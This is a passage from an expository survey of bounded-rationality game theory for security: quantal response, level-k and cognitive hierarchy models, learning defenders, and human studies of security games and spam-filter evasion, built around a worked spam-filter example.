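where u is his expected payoff and λ is his rationality parameter. If λ is zero, every attack is equally likely, however bad it is for him. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of the best attack goes to 1, and the rule becomes an ordinary best response. With only two attacks, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−λx)), where x is its advantage in expected payoff over the second.

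The value of λ depends on the units of payoff. An analyst who restates payoffs in cents instead of dollars must divide λ by 100 to get the same forecast. In the filter example, λ = 10 means that an advantage of 0.1 in expected payoff multiplies the odds of choosing an action by about 2.7.

Suppose disguising a message lowers the attacker's payoff by c = 0.55 and he sees the filter. He does better with a plain message under either setting, by 0.05 if the filter is lenient and by 0.15 if it is strict. With λ = 10, he still disguises his message with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.378 under the lenient setting and 1 / (1 + e^1.5) = 0.182 under the strict one.

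| λ | Chance of disguise if lenient | Chance of disguise if strict | Expected loss if lenient | Expected loss if strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 10 | 0.378 | 0.182 | 0.589 | 0.523 |
| 20 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.534 | 0.469 |
| 50 | 0.076 | 0.001 | 0.438 | 0.450 |
| No mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.450 |

The defender should be lenient against an attacker who never errs, but strict against this one and any other with λ above zero and below about 44. His mistakes hurt her more than they hurt him. Under the lenient setting, a needless disguise lowers his payoff by 0.05 and hers by 0.50.

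An ARA defender who believes that the attacker never errs could reach exactly the same forecast if she is unsure of c and her beliefs about it follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) centred on 0.55 with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The two explanations are equivalent for a single decision. Their forecasts differ once she has watched him for a while, because an attacker with a fixed, unknown c would always do the same thing against the same filter, whereas an erratic one would keep varying.

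The defender's best strategy in the sequential game with c = 0.45 also works less well when the attacker makes mistakes. That strategy was to announce that she would be lenient just under half the time, which gave her a loss of only about 0.425. If the attacker's λ is 10, the same announcement gives her a loss of about 0.65, because he is nearly indifferent and so disguises about half the time. Being strict all the time would reduce her loss to 0.60. Even with λ = 200, she should be lenient only about a quarter of the time, so that disguise remains clearly worse for him.

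### Quantal response equilibrium

In the models so far, only the attacker errs, and he sees the filter. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) studies games in which every player errs and expects the others to err too. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are a quantal response to the actual choice probabilities of the others. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists and that, under the logit rule, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish.

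In the filter example with simultaneous choices, let c be 0.55 again and let both players have λ = 10. If p is the probability that she is lenient and q the probability that he disguises, equilibrium requires

q = 1 / (1 + exp(1.5 − p)) and p = 1 / (1 + exp(q − 0.5)).

The solution is p = 0.555 and q = 0.280, and the defender's expected loss is 0.550. If she never errs and the attacker knows it, he expects the lenient setting and disguises with probability 0.378. That is still too rare to justify the strict setting, so she chooses the lenient one, and her expected loss is 0.589. His λ is 10 in both cases, so his behavior changes only because his belief about how often she errs changes.

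Quantal response equilibrium therefore requires an assumption about knowledge again. To forecast attacks from the equilibrium, the defender needs to know what the attacker believes about her mistakes, as well as how prone he is to making his own. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) describes one way to justify the concept. Each player's payoffs include random disturbances that only that player sees, while the basic payoffs and the distribution of the disturbances are common knowledge. A quantal response equilibrium is then a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Players might instead form correct beliefs through long experience of each other, but a defender has little chance of doing so against a spammer who changes his methods every month.

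Most security work that uses quantal response drops the equilibrium. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) assume that only the attacker makes errors. The defender computes her strategy with software, and because the attacker observes that strategy before he acts, errors on her side could only hurt her. He doesn't need to guess what she will do, so level-k reasoning has no role here either. She needs to know his payoffs and his λ, but not his beliefs.

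### Computing a defence

Her problem is to choose a defence x, for example the weights of a filter or the probabilities of patrolling various places, so as to

minimise Σ q(a | x) · loss(a, x), summed over the attacks a.

Both factors change with x, and the problem is generally non-convex, so a local search can stop at a defence that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Yang and colleagues run a local search from many random starting points and keep the best result. This usually gives a good answer but doesn't guarantee the best one.

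A further difficulty with a learned filter is that the sum runs over every possible attack. Naveiro and colleagues' spam test uses 54 words. If a message contains 20 of them, a spammer could add some of the other 34 in about 17 billion ways. The defender would have to sample attacks or assume the spammer makes only a few changes.

The logit rule suits gradient-based training better than a best response does, because the attacker's choice probabilities change smoothly with the defence, whereas a best response can jump from one attack to another after a tiny change. The logit probabilities maximise the attacker's expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of his choice, which measures how evenly he spreads probability over his options.

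Aryaman Reddi and colleagues built a training method on this fact in 2024. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, one program learns to control a simulated robot while a second learns to push it off balance. The ideal result is a Nash equilibrium between the two, but training often fails to find it. Reddi and colleagues added an entropy term to the objective, which turns the target into a quantal response equilibrium, and then gradually reduced the adversary's randomness until it was fully rational. On simulated walking and navigation tasks, robots trained this way performed better and coped better with disturbances than robots trained against a fully rational adversary from the start. This is evidence that bounded rationality can make training easier, but not evidence about how human attackers behave.

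### Human attackers in security games

The evidence about human attackers comes mainly from security games, in which a defender with a few guards protects a larger number of targets. She announces the probability x_t that target t has a guard, and the attacker then picks one target. He gains R_t if it is unguarded and suffers a penalty P_t, a negative number, if it is guarded, so his expected payoff is

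x_t · P_t + (1 − x_t) · R_t.

Yang and colleagues turned this into a web game, "The Guards and the Treasure", with three guards and eight gates, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players see each gate's reward, penalty and probability of being guarded. One gate, for example, has a reward of 8, a penalty of 3 and a 0.59 probability of being guarded, so its expected payoff is about 1.5.

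*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) used the game to test a defence called BRQR, for "best response to quantal response". The extended study of 2013 recruited paid players on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It compared the new defences with three others: one that assumes a perfectly rational attacker, one that maximises the defender's worst result, and COBRA, which had been the most successful against human players until then. COBRA assumes that the attacker may pick any target whose expected payoff is within a fixed distance of the best. BRQR earned the defender significantly more than COBRA did.

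In 2012, a method that does without a model of human choice overtook BRQR. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, objected that defenders rarely have enough data to estimate λ, and that a defence tuned to the wrong λ may do badly. Their method, MATCH, limits the damage from mistakes in proportion to what they cost the attacker. Stated in terms of losses, the defender looks for the lowest level G such that she loses

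- at most G if he picks his best target;
- at most G + β · (what the mistake costs him) if he picks any other.

With β = 0, MATCH is a worst-case defence, and with a very large β it becomes the Stackelberg solution. Pita and colleagues set β = 1. In the filter example with c = 0.55, that gives G = 0.85 for the lenient setting and 0.70 for the strict one, so MATCH also selects the strict setting.

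Pita and colleagues compared the two methods in 104 versions of the game with different payoffs; earlier studies had used at most ten. Their 363 participants played 8,823 games. MATCH did at least as well as BRQR in over 90% of the versions and ran orders of magnitude faster. This result counts against quantal response because BRQR's λ came from earlier data on human players, while nobody had tuned β.

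Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the fault lay in the payoffs rather than in the randomness. People may not multiply probabilities by rewards in their heads. They replaced the expected payoff in the logit rule by a weighted sum,

w₁ · x_t + w₂ · R_t + w₃ · P_t,

which they called subjective utility. Fitting it to 33 people's choices in ten games, with λ fixed at 1, gave weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. By these weights, ten more percentage points of coverage put a player off about as much as 2.7 fewer points of reward.

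They then checked the predictions on 100 other sets of payoffs. The distribution of players' choices was statistically compatible with the original logit rule in 8% of them and with the new version in 51%. The original rule had beaten COBRA even though it described people's choices quite badly. A defence can succeed without an accurate forecast for every target if the forecast's errors are in the right direction, so success in the game is weak evidence for the model behind it.

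In the main experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. Nguyen and colleagues compared the defence based on subjective utility with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs and counted the significant differences.

| Attackers and game | New defence better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets, workers' weights | 6 | 13 | 3 |
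| Online workers, 24 targets, weights from 8 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were serving or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. They chose better than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 under the original rule, compared with 0.77 for the workers. An extra point of expected payoff multiplied the odds of an attack by about 2.5 for the experts and 2.2 for the workers. Both groups were far from perfectly rational. Against the experts, the defence that assumes a perfectly rational attacker did worse than the new defence on all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was significant on 19 of them.

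Nguyen and colleagues conclude emphatically that modelling human behaviour is worthwhile, and their comparison with the original MATCH supports this. They also built an improved MATCH, with subjective utility in place of expected payoff and a β chosen with the help of the fitted model. The quantal response defence was significantly better than this version five times and worse three times, which is close to a draw. Most of the gain seems to come from knowing what people attend to, and a defender can use that knowledge in either kind of method. The 22 sets of payoffs were ones where the methods recommended clearly different defences, so the choice of method would matter less in a typical game.

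In all these games, earlier attacks had no effect on later ones, but real poachers and spammers come back and learn from what happened last time. To study this, Debarun Kar and colleagues (2015) had the same online participants play a poaching game repeatedly over several weeks. Their model, SHARP, makes a participant more likely to attack the kind of target where he succeeded before and less likely to attack the kind where he failed. It also allows for his distorting probabilities, and it gives less weight to early data, because the first rounds expose him to only a few combinations of coverage and reward. Defences based on SHARP did better over the rounds than defences based on subjective utility alone. By their analysis, more data of the same kind would not have closed the gap, because the attackers had faced too few situations.

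Kinsey's *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data* also describes two systems that use quantal response outside the laboratory. PROTECT plans patrols for the US Coast Guard with the original logit rule, and PAWS plans ranger patrols in parks in Uganda and Malaysia with the subjective-utility version. On records of real poaching, however, a richer model called CAPTURE predicted attacks better than subjective utility did, and a set of decision trees called INTERCEPT then did better than CAPTURE with much less computation. With enough records, a defender may not need the logit rule to forecast attacks.

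### What a fitted λ can predict

A defender usually estimates λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed attacks most probable. In a laboratory, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs because the experimenter set them. A mail service doesn't know them, so it has to estimate c as well. If 37.8% of messages are disguised under the lenient filter, c = 0.55 with λ = 10 fits, but so does c = 0.51 with λ = 50. For the strict filter, the first pair predicts 18% disguise and the second 0.4%. The service cannot tell which pair is right from the lenient filter's records alone.

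Even a well-estimated λ may not carry over to other games. Haile and colleagues point out that most studies fit a new value for each treatment. They cite one formal test that rejected a single error distribution for all treatments, and other work in which the best-fitting distribution changed with the scale of the payoffs or as players gained experience. Nguyen and colleagues found more encouraging results. Weights fitted to online workers still helped against intelligence experts and in a game with three times as many targets, though they helped less in both cases. Refitting restored most of the advantage in the larger game.

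More fundamentally, Haile and colleagues prove that quantal response can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some positive probability and the analyst is free to choose the distribution of errors. Suppose that an attacker with c = 0.55 disguises 90% of his messages under the lenient filter, although this lowers his payoff by 0.05 each time. The analyst can reproduce this behaviour by assuming that the attacker's error about disguise is +0.06 with probability 0.9 and −0.54 with probability 0.1. The average error is zero, but disguise looks better to the attacker 90% of the time. A good fit to one game therefore doesn't support the theory unless the analyst restricted the errors in advance.

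Goeree and colleagues call this critique irrelevant in practice, because nearly every application assumes errors that are independent and identically distributed across actions. Under that assumption the better action must be more likely, so the probability of disguise in this example could not exceed 50%. This answers the charge that the theory has no empirical content, but leaves open whether the assumption is right for attackers. Haile and colleagues give reasons to doubt it, including that similar actions probably have similar errors.

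This matters a good deal for classifiers because attackers have many nearly identical tricks. Suppose the attacker could use either of two innocent words, with the same cost and the same effect. The logit rule counts these as two separate actions, so with c = 0.55 and λ = 10 the total chance of disguise under the lenient filter rises from 0.378 to 0.548, even though his incentives haven't changed. If the defender listed thousands of useless edits, the rule would predict that almost any attacker nearly always makes one. She therefore has to group similar attacks before she applies the rule.

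Haile and colleagues recommend testing the theory across related games while holding the distribution of errors fixed. In the filter example, this test doesn't depend on the logit formula. Switching from lenient to strict makes disguise less attractive by 0.1, so under the theory the share of disguised messages cannot rise. If it did, the defender would have to give up either quantal response with fixed errors or her estimate of the payoffs.

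Attackers can also tamper with the estimate. Kinsey reviews studies in which an attacker behaves untypically while the defender gathers data, then exploits the defence she bases on it. In the filter example, an attacker with c = 0.45 could send only plain messages for a month. Under a lenient filter he loses 0.05 per message by doing this, but he looks like someone for whom disguise is not worthwhile. If she stays lenient as a result, he can disguise everything, and she loses 0.90. One proposed counter-measure is to work out the range of λ that honest attackers might have, given that some of the data may be false, and choose the defence with the best worst case over that range.

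### People trying to get past a spam filter

Security games leave out the hardest part of attacking a classifier, which is finding out how it works. *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) came closer to this problem by asking 265 people on Mechanical Turk to edit spam and phishing messages so that they passed a filter while staying close to the original. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier with 500 words as features, classified about 91% of ordinary test mail correctly. Participants had 20 attempts per task. After each attempt, they learned whether the message had passed and, if it had, saw a score that fell with the number of changes. They could earn between $1 and $5 per task.

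For some tasks, the filter reversed its verdict at random 10% of the time. Participants did worse against this noisy filter, scoring 20.3 on average, compared with 26.9 against the ordinary filter, on a scale from 10 to 100. The noisy filter blocked 82% of their attempts, and the ordinary filter blocked 77%. Random reversals alone should have helped participants, because when a filter blocks most messages, reversals let through more messages than they stop. If the 82% includes the reversals, the filter's original verdict must have been "spam" for about 90% of attempts. The noise made it harder for participants to learn what the filter blocked.

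Ke and colleagues recommend that real filters include a little noise. Ten per cent noise would be far too much for most mail services, as it would lower accuracy on ordinary mail from about 91% to 83% and block a tenth of the legitimate messages that now get through. They acknowledge the trade-off but did not test smaller amounts. They also found that messages were harder to disguise when the filter used more of the words in them. This is evidence against the common practice of training on as few features as possible, but the study used only ten original messages, and other differences between them may have contributed to the result.

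The logit rule would not capture the pattern in the participants' mistakes. Participants improved with practice, so no single λ would describe all their attempts. They spent less time on the next attempt after several failures in a row, and more time after a better score. Synonyms made up less than 3% of their edits, while changes of one or two letters made up over 45%. An attacker who doesn't know the filter can respond only to the expected payoffs he guesses from earlier attempts.

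Ke and colleagues therefore simulated their participants with a separate classifier for each word in the filter, rather than with quantal response. Each classifier predicted whether a participant would change that word next, based on the participant's last two attempts, scores and background. The simulated participants scored 29.9 on average against the ordinary filter and 20.8 against the noisy one, close to the real figures of 26.9 and 20.3. The model reproduces the effect of noise well, but its training data came from people facing these same two filters. A defender testing a very different filter would need new participants or a theory of how people search for ways past a filter.

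## Attackers who reason a limited number of steps: level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Level-k reasoning models an attacker who reasons only a few steps, whereas quantal response models one who makes random mistakes. A level-0 player does not think about his opponent at all. A level-1 player best responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-k player best responds to an opponent at level k − 1. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson (1994) and Rosemarie Nagel (1995) developed the model to explain how people play games in experiments. In adversarial risk analysis, it stops the regress of beliefs at a definite level and does not require either player to be right about the other.

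### How researchers measure levels

Researchers usually test level-k reasoning with a guessing game. Each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is 50. In a large group, a level-1 player therefore guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2, and a level-k player guesses 50 · (2/3)^k. The Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, but people often guess higher. Researchers take a guess near 33 as a sign of level 1 and a guess near 22 as a sign of level 2.

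A level-2 player in this model is certain that everybody else is at level 1, which is an odd thing to be certain of. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model in 2004, in which each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. A level-k player believes that the share of level-h players among the others is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [ f(0) + … + f(k − 1) ], where f(h) = e^(−τ) · τ^h / h!

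Here f is a Poisson distribution, and τ is the average level in the population. Each player correctly judges the relative proportions of the levels below her but assumes that nobody else is at her own level or above. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so she guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) connects the two models by giving level h the weight p^(k−h) · f(h) in a level-k player's beliefs. Setting p to 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy, and as p approaches 0 the weight concentrates on level k − 1, as in the level-k model.

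An action reveals a player's level only if different levels choose different actions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a bargaining game, based on one researchers had used to measure depth of reasoning, in which level 0 and level 2 make the same proposal. Even the guessing game fails as a test with only two players. The lower number then always wins, so every level from 1 upwards guesses 0, as Liu (2024) notes in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*.

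### The cycle in the filter example

With c = 0.45 and simultaneous choices, best responses in the filter example form a cycle, and each level is one step further along it. Suppose a level-0 attacker sends a plain message and a level-0 defender is lenient, perhaps because that is the default setting. The level-1 defender is then lenient because she expects a plain message, the level-2 attacker disguises his because he expects her to be lenient, and so on.

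| Level | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain | Lenient |
| 1 | Disguised | Lenient |
| 2 | Disguised | Strict |
| 3 | Plain | Strict |
| 4 | Plain | Lenient |

The pattern repeats every four levels. A defender who mistakes a level-2 attacker for a level-1 attacker loses nothing, because both disguise their messages. If she mistakes a level-3 attacker for a level-2 attacker, she chooses the wrong setting, and an error of two levels always leads to the wrong setting. She loses only 0.05 whichever setting she wrongly chooses, far less than the 0.50 she could lose by misjudging c in the sequential game. But she can use the model to choose a setting only if she already knows the attacker's level.

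The defender's best choice varies less under the cognitive hierarchy. With τ = 1.5 and the same level-0 players, every attacker from level 1 upwards disguises his message, because he always believes that more than half of defenders are lenient. Level-0 players make up 22% of attackers, so 78% disguise their messages. The defender should be strict, because her expected loss is then 0.761, compared with 0.788 if she is lenient. Being strict remains better for any τ between about 0.7 and 2.7. At τ = 3, attackers from level 3 upwards believe that most defenders are strict, so they send plain messages. The share of disguised messages falls to 37%, so the defender should be lenient.

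Random mistakes can also weaken the cycle. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), a study of self-driving cars, lets players at each level choose by the logit rule instead of always best responding. Under this rule with λ = 10, attackers at levels 0, 2 and 4 in the filter example would disguise their messages with probabilities 0, 0.53 and 0.50, so the higher levels soon approach the mixed equilibrium.

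### Threatened Markov decision processes

A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly can try to learn his level. A common method for repeated decisions is Q-learning, which keeps a table Q(s, a) of the total reward that the learner expects after taking action a in state s. After each step, she updates the entry to

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the reward she has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over her next action a′. The number α sets how fast she learns, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Q-learning works poorly when an opponent affects the rewards and changes his behaviour as he learns.

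Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to what they call threatened Markov decision processes. The table now has an entry for each combination of state, own action a and opponent's action b, and the learner has a forecast p(b | s) of what he will do. The update becomes

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, b) + α · [ r + γ · max Σ p(b′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′, b′) ],

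where the sum is over his next action b′ and the maximum is again over her next action a′. She then usually chooses the action with the highest average value Σ p(b | s) · Q(s, a, b), with an occasional random action to keep learning. The filter example has only one state. If the defender ignores later rewards, her table comes to contain her four losses with a minus sign, and she weights them by her forecast, as in adversarial risk analysis.

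For a non-strategic opponent, she bases the forecast on how often he has chosen each action. A level-2 learner assumes that he forecasts her actions in this way, so after each round she does the following:

1. She observes both actions and both rewards.
2. She updates an estimate of the opponent's own table, as if he were a level-1 learner.
3. She derives his likely next action from that table.
4. She updates her own table with this forecast.

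Each further level adds a table, so the work grows in proportion to k. Gallego and colleagues prove that the update converges, but only if the opponent's behaviour does not change over time.

When the defender does not know the attacker's level, she keeps a model of him for each possible level and a count for each model. She adds 1 to a model's count whenever it predicts his action correctly, and treats the counts as relative probabilities. This is more cautious than Bayes' rule. If one model is always right and another is right half the time, the probabilities settle at 2/3 and 1/3, whereas Bayes' rule would eventually bring the second model's probability close to zero.

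### Results in repeated games

Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, first tried the method on small repeated games. In Stag Hunt, two players each gain 2 if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Two ordinary Q-learners kept switching between cooperating and defecting. When a level-1 learner, which treats the other player as non-strategic, replaced one of them, both players settled on cooperation.

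In a harder benchmark test, the learner chooses between two boxes, one worth +50 and the other −50. The opponent keeps a running estimate of which box the learner prefers and puts the +50 in the other.

| Learner | Typical reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | about −20 |
| Level 1, with more weight on recent actions | 0 |
| Level 2 | about 40 |

The level-2 learner did well even though its opponent was not the level-1 Q-learner it assumed. More levels of reasoning did not always help. A level-3 learner exploited a level-2 opponent but not a level-1 opponent, because it overestimated the level-1 opponent's reasoning. A learner with models of both levels identified which one it was facing.

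A revised version of the paper adds tests against more recent learning algorithms, including LOQA, which tries to steer what its opponent learns. In the game of Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both lose 4 if neither does. When the level-2 learner played LOQA, neither gave way and both kept losing 4. A learner that averaged over several opponent models inferred that LOQA would not give way, so it gave way itself and lost 2, the best possible result against an opponent that never does. Gallego and colleagues conclude that no fixed level is best. They suggest starting at a low level, trying the next one for a while and keeping it only if rewards improve. They did not test learners above level 3.

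The method assumes that each side eventually sees the other's actions and rewards. Gallego and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that intrusion logs, forensic evidence and threat reports often reveal what an attacker did and how much damage he caused. But such records don't show what the attack was worth to him. A mail service can count disguised messages without learning c, and the estimate of the attacker's table depends on c. In the box experiment, they assumed that the attacker's reward was the opposite of the defender's, and two other scales for his reward gave similar results. All three versions reward the attacker for the same outcomes, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the defender is wrong about which outcomes the attacker wants.

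### Choosing a policy for an unknown level

Estimating the opponent's level and then using the best response to it can lead to a worse choice, even when the estimate is as good as the evidence allows. Suppose that the attacker in the filter example is at level 0 with probability 0.4 and at levels 1 and 2 with probability 0.3 each. The most likely level is 0, and the best response to it is the lenient setting. But attackers at levels 1 and 2 disguise their messages, so the probability of disguise is 0.6. The expected loss is 0.70 with the lenient setting and 0.69 with the strict one.

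*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in a simulated chase. Two pursuers try to catch an evader on a 25-by-25 grid before it reaches its destination, and obstacles often hide it from them. The researchers trained evaders at levels 1 to 8, starting from a simple level-0 evader, and nine pursuit policies, each an approximate best response to one evader level. At every step, a selector picks one of the nine policies without access to the evader's level.

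They compared three selectors. The first identified the evader's level with a classifier trained on chases in which each side kept to a single policy. The second also used a classifier, but trained it on chases that the selector's own choices had produced. The third learned by trial and error which policy brought the most reward, without trying to identify the evader's level. It earned 11.2% more reward than the second selector and 19.8% more than the first.

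The nine policies were specialised, in that the policy trained for a given evader had a win rate 32% higher on average than the others when used from the start of a chase. Yet the best selector used the matching policy only intermittently, and late in a chase no more often than random choice would have. Kalanther and colleagues explain that a best response trained from the start of a chase may not suit positions reached under other policies. To check this, they revealed the evader's true level partway through a chase and switched to the matching policy. The later the switch, the worse the pursuers performed, and after a long enough delay the pursuers did worse than with the reward-based selector, which never learned the level.

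The reward-based selector also performed about as well as a policy trained directly on the pursuers' movements, with 60% fewer training steps, not counting the 340 million used to train the evaders and pursuit policies. The paper considers the comparison fair because both methods trained against the same evaders. It acknowledges that the reward-based selector is harder to train than the classifiers. A larger limitation for security is that the test and training evaders came from the same set, and each kept its level throughout a chase. A spammer can change his level or use a method that fits no level.

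### People defending against a learning attacker

In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) examined whether a forecast based on the cognitive hierarchy helps human defenders. Their 80 participants, all software and IT workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each played 40 rounds against a program that used Q-learning with a neural network. In each round, the participant chose one of six vulnerable points in a cloud system to defend, and the program chose one to attack. Half the participants saw only the payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw where an attack was likely to lead, given as probabilities calculated from a model of the attacker.

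The forecast made no reliable difference. Participants who saw it protected 85.9% of the data by value, and those who did not protected 85.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. According to the paper, a study with 40 people in each group was likely to detect only a fairly large effect. The measure also limited how large the effect could be, because the defender could lose at most one of the six points in a round. And the attacker chose mostly at random in the early rounds, so there was little to forecast.

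In the last ten rounds, when the attacker was mostly using what it had learned, both groups of people scored slightly higher on average than the two automated defenders, which had led in rounds 11 to 20. Aref and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, since the spreads of the scores overlapped and simulated runs are not comparable to human participants.

People clearly tended to defend a point again after a success and to move away from it after a failure. After a success, they chose the same point again 36% of the time with the forecast and 27% without it. After a failure, they did so 13% of the time with the forecast and 8% without it. A random choice would repeat the point 17% of the time. The automated defenders showed no such pattern. An attacker who noticed this habit could benefit by avoiding points that had just been defended successfully. The paper suggests that the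 habit may reflect a dislike of losses, but adds that a simple rule of staying after a win and moving after a loss would look the same.

Aref and colleagues assumed that the human played at level 1 and the program at level 0, and did not measure how far ahead participants thought. They do not present the study as a test of whether cognitive hierarchy describes how people play. They also do not extend their results to professional security teams, because workers chose which version of the game to join and the network was artificial.

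### Language models as players

An automated attacker may not reason the same number of steps as a person, so researchers have large language models play the same kinds of games as people. *CHBench* (2025) describes each model's choices as a mixture of levels 0 to 3. In one study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models of different sizes play the guessing game. The study follows earlier evidence that smaller models struggle to reason consistently about what others think.

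*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that larger models reason at higher levels and that a model keeps its level throughout a repeated game, whereas people adjust theirs. It also proposes that a model retrieves a level suited to the general kind of game instead of working one out from the particular payoffs. If a model did keep its level, the defender could learn it from experience. But if the level depended on the kind of game, the model's score in the guessing game would be little help in predicting how it disguises spam.

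A low guess is also ambiguous, because the guessing game is a textbook example and a model might guess 0 after seeing the answer in its training data. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) criticises earlier tests for examining whether models behave strategically without isolating the mechanism behind the behaviour. It proposes varying how strongly the players' results depend on each other and what feedback they receive. Until such tests separate reasoning from recall, the attacks a defender observes are better evidence for her than a model's level in a laboratory game.

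### Where the levels come from

Every level depends on level 0, which the modeller chooses. The most common choice is a player who picks every action with equal probability. In the filter example with c = 0.45, a defender facing such an attacker expects disguise half the time and is indifferent between her settings. A small change in c can also reverse the level-2 defender's choice. Against a random defender, a level-1 attacker disguises his message if c is 0.44 and sends it plain if c is 0.46, so the level-2 defender is strict in the first case and lenient in the second.

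Models differ in how they define the levels. The level-0 attacker of Aref and colleagues is a program that learns from its own payoffs instead of playing randomly. In *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025), the defender moves first, and the attacker responds to a defender at his own level instead of one level below. The same level number can therefore describe quite different behaviour in two models. A defender can reduce this problem by basing level 0 on evidence, such as the messages that spammers sent before she had a filter.

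A person's level can also change with experience. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) used data from 394 students who each played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. The students chose a strategy for each whole game and, in the first and last games, stated what they thought others would choose. Those beliefs help identify a student's level because the same choice can fit more than one level. A student may always defect because she thinks others choose at random, which is level 1, or because she thinks they will always defect, which is level 2. Students were more likely to be at level 2 in the last game than in the first, and those with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1.

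If spammers learn in the same way, past behaviour can mislead a defender. In the filter example, an attacker who moves from level 2 to level 3 stops disguising his messages, but a defender who judges him by his record would still be strict. A person's level also may not carry over to other games. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber found in 2015 that people's levels in one family of games were uncorrelated with their levels in another.

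Liu raises a more basic question, which is whether the hierarchy really avoids common knowledge. In her model, "level k" is only a label for what a player believes, and nothing limits how far anyone can reason. She imposes three conditions on beliefs:

- a level-k player believes that the other player has a lower level;
- everyone expects a level-0 player to choose each action with equal probability;
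- the relative probabilities of the lower levels come from one distribution f.

She then assumes that the players are rational and that there is common belief in both their rationality and these conditions. Common belief is like common knowledge, except that the beliefs can be false. A level-k player then needs at most k steps of reasoning, because further steps would not change the player's choice. The players choose exactly what the cognitive hierarchy predicts, except in games with ties, such as the filter example with c = 0.45 and random level-0 players.

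We therefore cannot tell from observed choices whether players are unable to think further or have no reason to. If they are unable to, the model needs no endless chain of beliefs. If they are able to, Liu's account replaces common knowledge of the payoffs and of f with common belief in them and in the description of level 0. She also shows that the hierarchy's predictions are an equilibrium of a Bayesian game without a common prior. For example, players at levels 5 and 7 can be in equilibrium even though the level-5 player assigns zero probability to the other's true level.

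Liu's conditions are sufficient for the hierarchy's predictions, but she does not claim they are necessary. A defender can still use levels to forecast attacks if they predict well, whatever the attacker believes. But even a short chain of reasoning requires some agreement about its starting point, the naive spammer's behavior. A level-3 defender has to know what a level-2 attacker thinks a level-1 defender expects from a naive spammer. If the attacker thinks the level-1 defender expects disguise, he will expect a strict filter and send his message undisguised, and a level-3 defender who assumed otherwise will have chosen the wrong filter setting.

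## Players with wrong models of the game: hypergames and Berk–Nash equilibrium

Quantal response and level-k models allow for careless or limited thinking, but their players usually know the available actions and the payoffs. Attackers and defenders can also be wrong about the game itself. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, give the example of NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of Petya, which is ransomware (a program that locks files and demands payment), so many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. NotPetya's makers had designed it to destroy data, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

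Three concepts describe players with wrong models.

| Concept | What a player can be wrong about | What his belief has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Hypergame | Anything, including which actions exist | Nothing, because the analyst simply describes each player's view |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | The results of actions that he does not take | It fits everything he observes |
| Berk–Nash equilibrium | Anything that his family of models leaves out | It is the best fit within that family |

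### Hypergames

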